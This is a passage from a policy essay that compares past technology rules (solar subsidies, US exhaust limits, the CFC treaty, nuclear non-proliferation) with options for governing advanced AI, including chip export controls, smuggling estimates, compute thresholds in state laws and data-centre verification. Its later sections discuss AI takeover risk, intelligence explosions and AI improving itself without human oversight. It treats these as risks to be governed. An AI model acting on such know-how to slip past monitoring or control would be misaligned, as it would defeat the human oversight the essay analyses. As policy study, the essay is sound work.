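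In 1994 Japan began paying households about half the cost of a rooftop solar system, and it cut the payment as prices fell. Germany went further in 2000 with a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for each unit of solar electricity sold to the grid. The first rate was about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, more than three times what households paid for electricity. Owners knew their income in advance, so banks would lend to them. From 2002 the rate for new systems fell in most years, though an amendment raised it in 2004, and the falling rate pushed manufacturers to cut their costs.

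Solar panel sales followed the subsidies closely. Gerarden (2022), in *Demanding Innovation*, shows that Japanese demand was low in 2010 and 2011, rose once the government introduced a feed-in tariff after the Fukushima disaster, and fell when it lowered the rate in 2015, although panels were still getting cheaper. German sales also fell after the subsidy cuts of 2012.

Manufacturers built much larger factories to meet this demand. Many were Chinese firms that at first sold mainly to Europe, and by 2010–15 Chinese companies made about two-thirds of the world's panels. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) gives typical figures for three years.

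| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per watt (2015 dollars) | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |
| Share of sunlight turned into electricity | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Thickness of the silicon wafer | 0.5 mm | 0.3 mm | 0.18 mm |
| Share of production free of faults | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| Yearly output of a typical factory | 1 MW | 13 MW | 1,000 MW |

Since the 1970s, the cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time cumulative production has doubled. At that rate, the drop from $29.07 to $1.08 takes about 15 doublings, or roughly a 30,000-fold increase in cumulative production. American nuclear reactors, by contrast, became more expensive as utilities built more of them.

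Panel prices have kept falling since 2012. *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026) gives an export price of 10.9 cents per watt for a common type of Chinese panel at the end of July. But the cost of new solar electricity has levelled off, at a world average of $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026), an annual survey by IRENA, an intergovernmental renewable energy agency. In 2024, solar power cost on average 41% less than the cheapest fossil alternative, according to IRENA's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025).

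These averages leave out the cost of storing electricity for the night. PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in ‘firm LCOE’* (2026) reports that solar and wind farms with storage can now supply power round the clock at prices that compete with fossil fuels, but only in places with plenty of sun or wind.

### How much of the fall came from policy

Kavlak and colleagues wrote the cost of a panel as an equation, which in simplified form is

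cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (watts per panel × share free of faults)

They assumed that factory costs per panel are proportional to K^(−0.27), where K is the factory's size, so a factory ten times as large has costs per panel about 46% lower. They then calculated how much each part of the equation contributed to the fall in cost. Better conversion of sunlight contributed most before 2001, at 24%, and larger factories contributed most afterwards, at 36%.

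They attributed each improvement to research, manufacturing experience or larger scale, and estimated that policies that expanded the market caused about 60% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* reports that they attributed roughly 30% to government-funded research.

The 60% figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that companies did half of the research, and did it because subsidies had created a market. If company research had achieved nothing, which Kavlak and colleagues think unlikely, the share would be about a third. The second is that policy caused all of the market's growth. Some customers, such as the operators of remote radio masts, would have bought panels without a subsidy, so 60% is probably somewhat high.

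Gerarden used a model of 15 manufacturers competing in Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world to estimate what would have happened without subsidies. If panels had improved just as fast, buyers would have installed 51% less solar capacity between 2010 and 2015. But firms with fewer customers have less reason to improve their panels, and once he allowed for this, the estimated reduction was 78%. German subsidies also led manufacturers to improve the panels they sold everywhere, and 86% of the extra capacity that resulted from these improvements was outside Germany.

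Gerarden's results depend on his model of how firms compete, and they cover only six years, when solar was already a large industry. They support the conclusion that subsidies greatly sped up solar power, but they can't show how long it would have taken to become cheap without subsidies.

### A limit that no car could meet

Governments can also make a better technology compulsory before anyone sells it, an approach that lawyers call technology-forcing. The 1970 Clean Air Act required American carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in exhaust by 90% in 1975 models, and nitrogen oxides by the same amount a year later. No car on sale met these limits. Senator Edmund Muskie, the main sponsor, argued that Congress should decide what public health required, even if the industry did not yet know how to achieve it. Companies could be fined up to $10,000 for each car that broke the rules.

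Competition had done little to clean up cars before then. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the leading carmakers of colluding to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it.

The Act let carmakers ask for one extra year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused in 1972, but an appeals court told it to reconsider, and in 1973 it granted the extra year and set weaker temporary limits. Congress and the EPA allowed further delays, partly because of the oil crisis. Carmakers had to meet the original limits for unburnt fuel and carbon monoxide with their 1980 and 1981 models. Congress relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides, and the original one took effect only in the mid-1990s. The government's threat was hard to carry out, since stopping sales would have shut down one of the country's largest industries.

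Even the weaker limits led carmakers to fit catalytic converters to most new American cars from the 1975 models. In a converter, exhaust flows over a honeycomb coated with platinum and similar metals, which help carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Later versions also break down nitrogen oxides. The engineer Eugene Houdry had patented a converter for cars in the 1950s, but lead in petrol ruined the metal coating. The EPA therefore required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974.

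Congress set emissions limits and let carmakers choose how to meet them. Honda met the 1975 limits with a new engine design and no catalytic converter, which undermined American companies' claims that the limits were impossible to meet.

According to the EPA, new cars now emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than 1970 models. Lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, partly because of separate limits on lead in petrol. Engineers would probably have made cars cleaner without the Act, but buyers had little reason to pay for a device that mostly benefited other people, and Houdry's converter went unused on ordinary cars for almost 20 years.

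### What fuel prices and standards do to invention

A policy's effect on what companies invent is harder to see than its effect on what they sell. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) studied 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. It counted only inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan, to leave out trivial ones. "Clean" patents covered electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, and "dirty" patents covered the internal combustion engine.

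Fuel taxes differ between countries, and carmakers sell in different places, so a tax rise in one country affects some companies more than others. Aghion and colleagues calculated a fuel price for each company by averaging national prices, weighted by where the company had patented before 1986 and by the size of each economy. A company with two-thirds of its patents in the United States and a third in Germany would be affected mostly by American prices. They compared how companies' inventions changed as these prices moved, controlling for worldwide trends.

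A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. A company was also more likely to invent clean technology if it had done so before, or if its inventors worked in countries where other firms were doing so. Aghion and colleagues call this path dependence. It makes an early push more valuable, because each clean invention makes later ones more likely, but it also keeps companies working on combustion engines if nothing changes. In their simulation, total clean knowledge overtook dirty knowledge only after 2030 if fuel prices stayed at 2005 levels, but by 2020 if prices rose permanently by 40%.

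The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The effects were less than half as large when the analysis used fuel taxes alone instead of the full fuel price, and the effect on clean patents disappeared with one alternative statistical method. Government research subsidies had no measurable effect on clean patents, but they did increase patents for more efficient petrol engines, which received most of the money.

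Emission rules also had no measurable effect in this study. This seems to conflict with the history of the catalytic converter, but the study measured rules on air pollutants such as carbon monoxide, and carmakers can meet those rules without giving up the petrol engine. *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* (Rozendaal and Vollebergh, 2021) cites two earlier studies which found that such rules increased patents for technologies that cut emissions.

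Rozendaal and Vollebergh studied limits on cars' fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions, which the EU and the United States tightened sharply around 2010. They measured how far the average carmaker was from the latest announced target. From 2000 to 2016, tougher targets strongly increased patents for electric and hydrogen cars. Fuel taxes seemed to help too, but changes in the pre-tax price of fuel did not, perhaps because companies expect taxes to last and oil prices to fluctuate. They found no sign that the standards reduced research on petrol engines.

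### Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Bans and support for substitutes can advance together, as they did for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These cheap, non-flammable chemicals were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would break down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and manufacturers switched to other propellants. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but mostly stopped around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely and the alternatives cost more.

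In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont resumed its research the next year, and in September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in the main CFCs by the end of the century. Companies now knew there would be a market for replacements, and as these appeared, governments moved faster. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money for the switch. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join.

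Every UN member has ratified the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover around 2066. Cheating was also easier to detect than cheating on biological weapons. In 2018 scientists reported that the atmosphere contained more of one CFC than declared production could explain. They traced much of the excess to eastern China, where emissions then fell.

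In 1987 many uses of CFCs had no replacement ready for sale, and the largest producer had stopped looking for one when it expected no rule. Barnett and colleagues could count the CFC rule as one that held because substitutes existed, but regulation created much of the supply of those substitutes. Many of the first replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

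### Costs and bad bets

Subsidies can be very expensive. In 2017 German electricity customers were paying a surcharge of almost 7 cents per kilowatt-hour to support renewables, and they had committed to 20 years of payments for solar panels whose price soon fell to a fraction of what it had been. Much of the benefit went to other countries, and most German panel makers went bankrupt. Gerarden notes that earlier studies generally found solar subsidies too high to justify by the pollution they prevented directly. The subsidies look much better if lower prices for later buyers are counted, especially for the world as a whole, but that does not make them a good deal for a German household in 2010. Germany could have waited for cheaper panels, though if every country had waited, prices would have fallen more slowly.

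Governments can also back the wrong technology. *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020), from ITIF, an American think tank critical of Chinese industrial policy, argues that China's subsidies cut prices but undermined promising alternatives to standard silicon panels. This is a drawback of rewarding volume, since a new design must compete with one that has already become cheap. Governments can reduce the risk by funding research on alternatives separately.

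Compulsory targets can fail. In 2007 Congress required American fuel suppliers to use 16 billion gallons a year of biofuel from grasses, wood and crop waste by 2022. Almost nobody learned to make the liquid fuel cheaply, and the EPA cut the target by about 96%. The Clean Air Act had also required something that nobody was selling, but engineers already knew that a catalyst could clean exhaust, while large biofuel plants were still unproven.

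Some of the fall in solar costs would have happened without solar policy. Until the mid-2000s, panel makers relied on silicon wafers that chipmakers had rejected, and they borrowed methods from the chip industry. Kavlak and colleagues attribute 18% of the fall in panel costs before 2001 to cheaper silicon, which had little to do with solar policy. But chipmakers had no reason to build solar factories a thousand times larger. Even if solar power would eventually have become cheap anyway, getting it earlier has avoided emissions that would have stayed in the atmosphere for centuries.

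### Reaching countries that have no rule

Unlike a ban, which works only where a government can enforce it, a cheaper technology can spread without any agreement. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, mainly because electricity from its grid had become expensive. Its farmers and factory owners had a reason to buy panels whether or not they cared about climate change. Dafoe's theory holds that competition forces countries to adopt technologies that give their rivals an advantage, and here the same pressure favours the cleaner technology.

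Making an alternative cheaper does not remove the harmful technology. In 2024 the world built more solar power than ever but also burned a record amount of coal, because demand for electricity was growing too. Governments got rid of CFCs by limiting their production as well as encouraging substitutes. Subsidies help only if the safer technology can do much the same job, and they work best for products that factories can make in large numbers, like solar panels.

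The gains can outlast the policy that produced them. In July 2025 Congress cut short the main American tax credits for solar power and electric cars. That will slow sales in the United States, where tariffs already make panels cost much more than elsewhere, but the factories in Asia and the knowledge of how to make cheap panels will remain.

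## When rules held, and how advanced AI compares

Few rules have had as lasting an effect on a technology as the solar subsidies. The table compares thirteen rules. "Rival cause" means the strongest explanation for the outcome other than the rule itself.

| Technology and lever | What changed | Size | How long | Strongest rival cause | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA: pause, then grant conditions (US, 1974) | Timing, form | Seven-month pause; longer for natural human genes | Under five years | DNA synthesis was getting faster anyway | Mostly, from 1978 |
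| Nuclear power: changing safety rules (US) | Amount, place | Two reactors begun and finished since 1978 | Almost 50 years | Poor management; slower growth in demand | Partly, since 2024 |
| GM crops: approval before sale (EU) | Amount, place | About 1 in 3,000 of the world's GM hectares | Over 25 years | Hostile shoppers; good conventional seed | Partly, for edited plants, from 2028 |
| Human cloning: bans | Whether anyone does it | No confirmed birth | About 30 years | High failure rate; weak demand | No |
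| Stem cells: funding limits (US, 2001) | Amount, who | Output 35–40% below the expected level | Until about 2007 | A general American decline in the field | Yes, 2009 |
| Encryption: export controls (US) | Timing, form | 40-bit keys in most browsers, not 128-bit | Five years; weak modes until 2016 | Operators who kept old software | Yes, 2000 |
| Nuclear weapons: treaty, inspections, supplier controls | Who | Nine states have them; 31 explored them | Since 1968 | American protection of allies | No |
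| Electricity: towns' right to buy (Britain, 1882) | Timing, form | £126,000 raised in 1883–86, £995,000 in 1887–88 | Six years | The 1882 crash; cheap gas | Amended 1888 |
| Transistor: free patent licences (US, 1956) | Who, form | About 17% more inventions built on Bell's patents | Lasting | Bell was already licensing the transistor | Business limits ended 1984 |
| Internet: privacy law (EU, 2018) | Amount | New apps fell by half | Months at least | Google's tighter rules for developers | No |
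| Solar power: subsidies | Timing, amount | About 60% of the fall in panel cost, 1980–2012 | Lasting | Silicon and methods from the chip industry | Cut back, but prices stayed low |
| Cars: exhaust limits (US, 1970) | Form | About 99% less of the common pollutants | Lasting | Engineers' own progress | Delayed, not dropped |
| CFCs: treaty phase-out (1987) | Amount, form | About 99% phased out | Almost 40 years | None strong | No |

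Of these rules, only the bans on cloning may have decided whether anyone used a technology at all. The others mostly changed how much people built, in what form, and where or by whom. Under the inevitability claim, all of these are more or less fixed.

Governments gave way quickest when a rule hurt domestic groups that could organise against it, such as electricity companies in the 1880s and software companies in the 1990s. The rules on reactors, GM crops and cloning lasted for decades partly because the people they hurt were few or scattered. Historians tend to write about disputed rules, so these thirteen are not a fair sample of all rules on technology.

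### Judging the three predictions

Barnett and colleagues expect rules to hold only where a good substitute exists. Europe's restrictions on GM crops are the best evidence for this, because farmers there had good conventional seed and lost only a modest amount of income. Geoengineering is the strongest counterexample. Its cheapest form is spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts estimates that this could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, and no other method would cool the planet as quickly. Climate scientists and activists have nevertheless blocked most research on it, including small experiments. The lack of profit may explain this restraint as well as moral concerns do, because the benefits would be spread across the world and no company could charge for them. Even so, while substitutes make a rule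 much easier to keep, some rules have held without one, and the CFC treaty itself created much of the supply of CFC substitutes.

The prediction that rules fail when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage rests almost entirely on nuclear weapons. The best evidence for it is how quickly the leading powers built the bomb. It also holds for threatened countries without a protector, but it is wrong about most others. The strongest counterexamples are capable countries such as Sweden and Japan, which held back from building the bomb. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's warning against generalising from a single case, which applies strongly here.

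Barnett and colleagues put AI in the same class as nuclear weapons because they think any nation that refuses it will quickly fall far behind. An earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), argues against this view that a machine that would probably destroy the people who switch it on gives them no advantage, and that no economic force compels them to build it. But governments and companies act on what they believe about the danger, and Grace accepts that they could be wrong.

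Encryption is the best evidence that rules delay technologies but never prevent them, because people abroad who used ordinary browsers got strong encryption about five years late. Cloning is the best evidence against this claim, although the danger of the procedure makes it a weak case. If the technology must arrive within ten years, the claim fails for American reactors, for GM crops in European fields and probably for cloning. If it has a century to arrive, hardly any of the rules in the table are old enough to test the claim.

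Grace thinks that people who worry about AI tend to dismiss any delay that isn't permanent and to treat any economic incentive as irresistible. Technologies can also be delayed for a long time without any rule against them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing. Bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from the mould until 1939.

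### Seven conditions that helped rules last

- A chokepoint, such as the equipment for making bomb material.
- Few actors, as in the small field of DNA splicing in 1975.
- Visible facilities, such as uranium enrichment plants.
- Gains that no single actor captures, such as the cleaner air that nuclear power would have brought.
- Substitutes, such as coal and gas in place of reactors.
- A shared taboo, such as the one against editing embryos.
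- Development that depends on wide use, as when American builders lost their skill with reactors once orders stopped.

No technology met all seven conditions. Limits on nuclear weapons met the first three, which partly made up for how badly some governments wanted the bomb. The cloning bans relied on the taboo and on weak demand.

### Chips, data centres and copies

Chips are a chokepoint for AI. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading chips. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) compared these chips with the materials for a bomb and reported that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power.

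Outsiders can find the data centres that train the leading models because they are large and use enormous amounts of electricity, but it is harder to find out what happens inside. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. The Bulletin adds that nuclear programmes separate civil and military work fairly clearly, whereas AI has no such separation.

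Inspectors would also need something to measure, and AI has no agreed equivalent of the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and write code. The next month Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the data but objected that loss misses what the later training adds (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of abilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137, so a limit on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

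Chip controls also do little about models that already exist. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones, and once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it, as was true of PGP. But running a model for millions of users still takes a data centre, so a government that controls chips can limit how widely people use it even after it has spread.

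### Better methods and fewer chips

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had assumed the models used much more. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called the low figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest models could still have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" of them.

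The worry comes down to a simple formula. Suppose that a model of a given ability takes C operations to train today, and that better methods divide that number by g each year. After t years,

operations needed = C / g^t

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured one part of g. They trained small models on every combination of public model designs and public datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on fairly easy tests. Better data cut the computing needed 12-fold over the period, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^24 in five years, and a rule on chips would have to reach users about 24 times smaller to have the same effect.

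Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, and they did not study the later stages of training, so the true rate for leading models could be quite different. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A developer with few chips would then gain less from each published method than a leading company does. Chips therefore remain a chokepoint for the most capable models at any given time, but controlling them does less each year to limit who can reach any fixed level of ability.

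### Money, rivalry and restraint

AI companies can collect much of the value they create, which reactor builders could not do. They charge customers directly and already earn billions of dollars. Drago recalls that one researcher turned down a billion dollars from Meta and reportedly accepted after the company added another half a billion. To Drago, this shows that talent is scarce and that skilled people can steer the field by choosing what to work on. Skilled people were also a bottleneck for textile machinery, but in AI the bottleneck may not last, because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research.

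Governments want AI for their armed forces and intelligence agencies. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a strategy in which the research organisation RAND advises the United States to preserve its ability to secure a geopolitical advantage on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. RAND also recommends funding ways to verify international agreements, so interest in military advantage does not rule out interest in restraint.

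Whether AI has a substitute depends on what a rule forbids. Barnett and colleagues argue that tools for human workers cannot replace full automation. A thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there, but a vacuum cleaner needs someone in the room to use it. Drago expects people to pay heavily for tools that keep them employable, but fears that if too many people lose their jobs first, such tools will end up like nuclear power, feasible but too expensive. If a rule covers only the next, more powerful generation of models, the closest substitute is the current generation, which already does much of what customers want. Current models would satisfy most businesses, but not a government that expects its rival to have a better one.

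A taboo is hard to establish in a field as large as AI. AI Impacts notes that the taboo on geoengineering held within a small community of climate scientists. After the editor of a major journal broke it, papers on the subject increased more than 20-fold in two years. AI has a huge research literature, and many people have built careers on it. Vermeer observes that even many people who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause ignored it. A narrower norm may be forming against letting AI improve itself without human oversight. Kaplan wrote that people must avoid this, and Pachocki's proposal has a similar aim. Faisal reports that in November Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, citing the same concern.

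AI also depends less on wide use than reactors or solar panels do. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator with access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR warns that much of it has more than one plausible interpretation. If the estimate is roughly right, a limit on sales would slow AI much less than the lack of orders slowed reactors, though it would still have some effect because sales help pay for chips.

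### The dispute over analogies

People who disagree about AI policy often disagree about which past technology AI resembles. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the prominent debates about AI's future are philosophical disagreements about technological change more than disputes about facts.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. The similarities they mention are that both technologies have civil and military uses and could do global harm. The differences they mention are that AI is software, changes faster, is led by private companies, and has had no event like Hiroshima to make countries agree on the danger. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* concludes that the analogy is a flawed basis for policy, especially because AI is a general-purpose technology.

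Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even if the two cases aren't very similar. It can supply concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapted nuclear deterrence to suggest that rivals might deter one another from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the project. It can also show what to avoid, as the failure of the Baruch Plan does, and make equally ambitious ideas respectable. This is a fair defence, but while nuclear history can help a government design a rule for AI, one case can't show how likely the rule is to hold.

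Vermeer argues that the right analogy depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI remains expensive and needs hardware that governments can track, something like nuclear inspection could work. If AI poses little danger, private bodies could set its standards, as engineers did for the internet. For AI that is both dangerous and cheap to develop, he warns against repeating the encryption controls and prefers the norms and partnerships that biologists relied on. In late 2026 the leading models fit the nuclear case fairly well, but the open-weight models trailing them are moving towards the cheap and dangerous case, so a government may need both approaches at once.

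The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to compare AI with electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience, meaning many defences spread across society. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their follow-up for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. The encryption controls support this view, but nuclear non-proliferation also drew on alliances, sanctions and inspections, and it has lasted more than half a century.

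*AI is not normal technology* objects that they infer "this resembles past technologies" from "impacts arrive gradually" without showing that it follows. In a later keynote talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, breaks the continuity. In a separate note, he called such a closed loop a more important and tractable target for regulation than the amount of computing used in training.

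The two camps therefore disagree mainly about how close such a loop is. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the earlier pace. Narayanan points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but what their users get has not grown explosively, because people still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. Both accounts are compatible with faster research that people still direct.

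### When one failure could be global

Most past technologies did harm roughly in proportion to how much of them people built. AI Impacts gives the example of nuclear waste, where two power plants are about twice as bad as one. But a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case rules as effective as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

How much partial success is worth depends on how dangerous each project is. Suppose that N developers each have the same independent chance p of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is

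1 − (1 − p)^N

The table shows what cutting the number of AI developers from 25 to nine would achieve. The figures come from nuclear weapons. Kennedy forecast as many as 25 nuclear-armed states, and there are nine today.

| Chance of catastrophe per developer (p) | With 25 developers | With 9 developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 9% |
| 5% | 72% | 37% |
| 30% | over 99.9% | 96% |

The cut removes more than half of the danger if each developer is fairly safe, but almost none if each is very dangerous, in which case only near-total restraint or safer methods would help. Treating the developers' risks as independent is crude, since companies that copy one another's methods would tend to make the same mistakes, but the pattern does not depend on exact figures.

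Delay works differently, because it gives people time to reduce p. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move computing power away from research that makes models more capable, and that an auditor check the figures. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would postpone an intelligence explosion, in which AI research done by AI accelerates out of control, by about a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to adopt a more durable policy.

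## What the record implies for rules on advanced AI

As of early November 2026, the United States had no federal law setting general rules for private AI systems, according to 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路*. Existing rules come from the Commerce Department, which controls chip exports, and from a few states, the European Union and the courts. Most of these rules have a fairly close precedent among earlier technologies, but a worldwide ban on a profitable, easily copied technology does not.

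### Export controls on chips

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell their most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department tightened the controls in 2023. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with them, but it lifted that restriction three months later. In January, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, loosened the controls further. Officials used to presume they would refuse licences for the more powerful H200, but they now consider each application on its merits. The exporter must show that its shipments to China will be no more than half of its American shipments, and an independent laboratory must test samples before the chips leave the country.

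In November the government changed direction. Chinese companies had been using data centres in other countries to rent chips they could not buy, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Most sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence.

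Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI's growth, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The researchers used two methods. The first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, giving about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the amount each seemed to sell, giving about 700,000.

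The 90% range for the combined estimate is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. Smuggling increased that computing power by a little over half on the central estimate, and more than doubled it at the top of the range.

*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes weak checks on chip buyers. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company accused of diverting chips to China, became a certified Nvidia partner in November 2023, when it had no customers and almost no money. It then raised billions of dollars and spent them on chips, which sellers could ship without a licence because on paper the company was not Chinese. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on a "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia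 customers kept supplying it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he had not known at the time about any diversion. He did not say how many chips Megaspeed had received.

It is harder to tell whether the controls have held back Chinese AI. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

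Tests of hacking ability showed a much wider gap. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit known flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, whereas the best models averaged 20 successes. By late November, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models might slip to nine months behind, partly because of the export controls.

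None of these figures isolates the effect of the controls. The first controls predate Epoch AI's comparison, so it includes no earlier period to compare with, and American companies also had far more money. There is better evidence that the controls changed what Chinese companies built. DW reports that these companies, short of the best chips, concentrated on open models that were "good enough".

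The closest precedent for American controls on chip exports is Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery. A chip, like a power loom, is hard to copy, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Some British machines got out despite the ban from the start, but foreign workshops took decades to build their own. If the chip controls follow the same course, Chinese companies would probably keep getting some American chips but be short of them for years. The politics look more like those of encryption, where the government made one exception after another before it gave up. The H200 decision was an exception of that kind. McGuire expects Congress to pass a bill by the end of the year that would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, which may make the next exception harder.

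### Thresholds based on training compute

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Anyone who develops such a model must publish a report about it and must tell the state within 72 hours of a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The public will not see the incident reports. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety plan. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A similar law has applied in California since January 2026, and one in Illinois starts in 2027. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and presumes that a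 model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk.

These thresholds are already wearing out. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations suggests that many of the strongest models fall outside the state laws, unless regulators count operations differently. If a model takes C operations to train today, the legal threshold is T, and better methods divide the requirement by g each year, a developer can train an equally capable model below the threshold after

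t = log(C / T) / log(g)

years. Take a model that needs ten times the threshold. At the 1.9-fold yearly improvement that Patel and Han measured in small models, it slips under the line in about 3.6 years. If methods improve fourfold a year, it takes 1.7. Legislators can lower the threshold to keep up, but each cut brings in more small developers and more harmless models.

Europe's GM rules, which exempted mutation breeding, had a similar flaw. Any method that saves computing power also saves AI companies money, so they can get round a rule based on computing power without setting out to.

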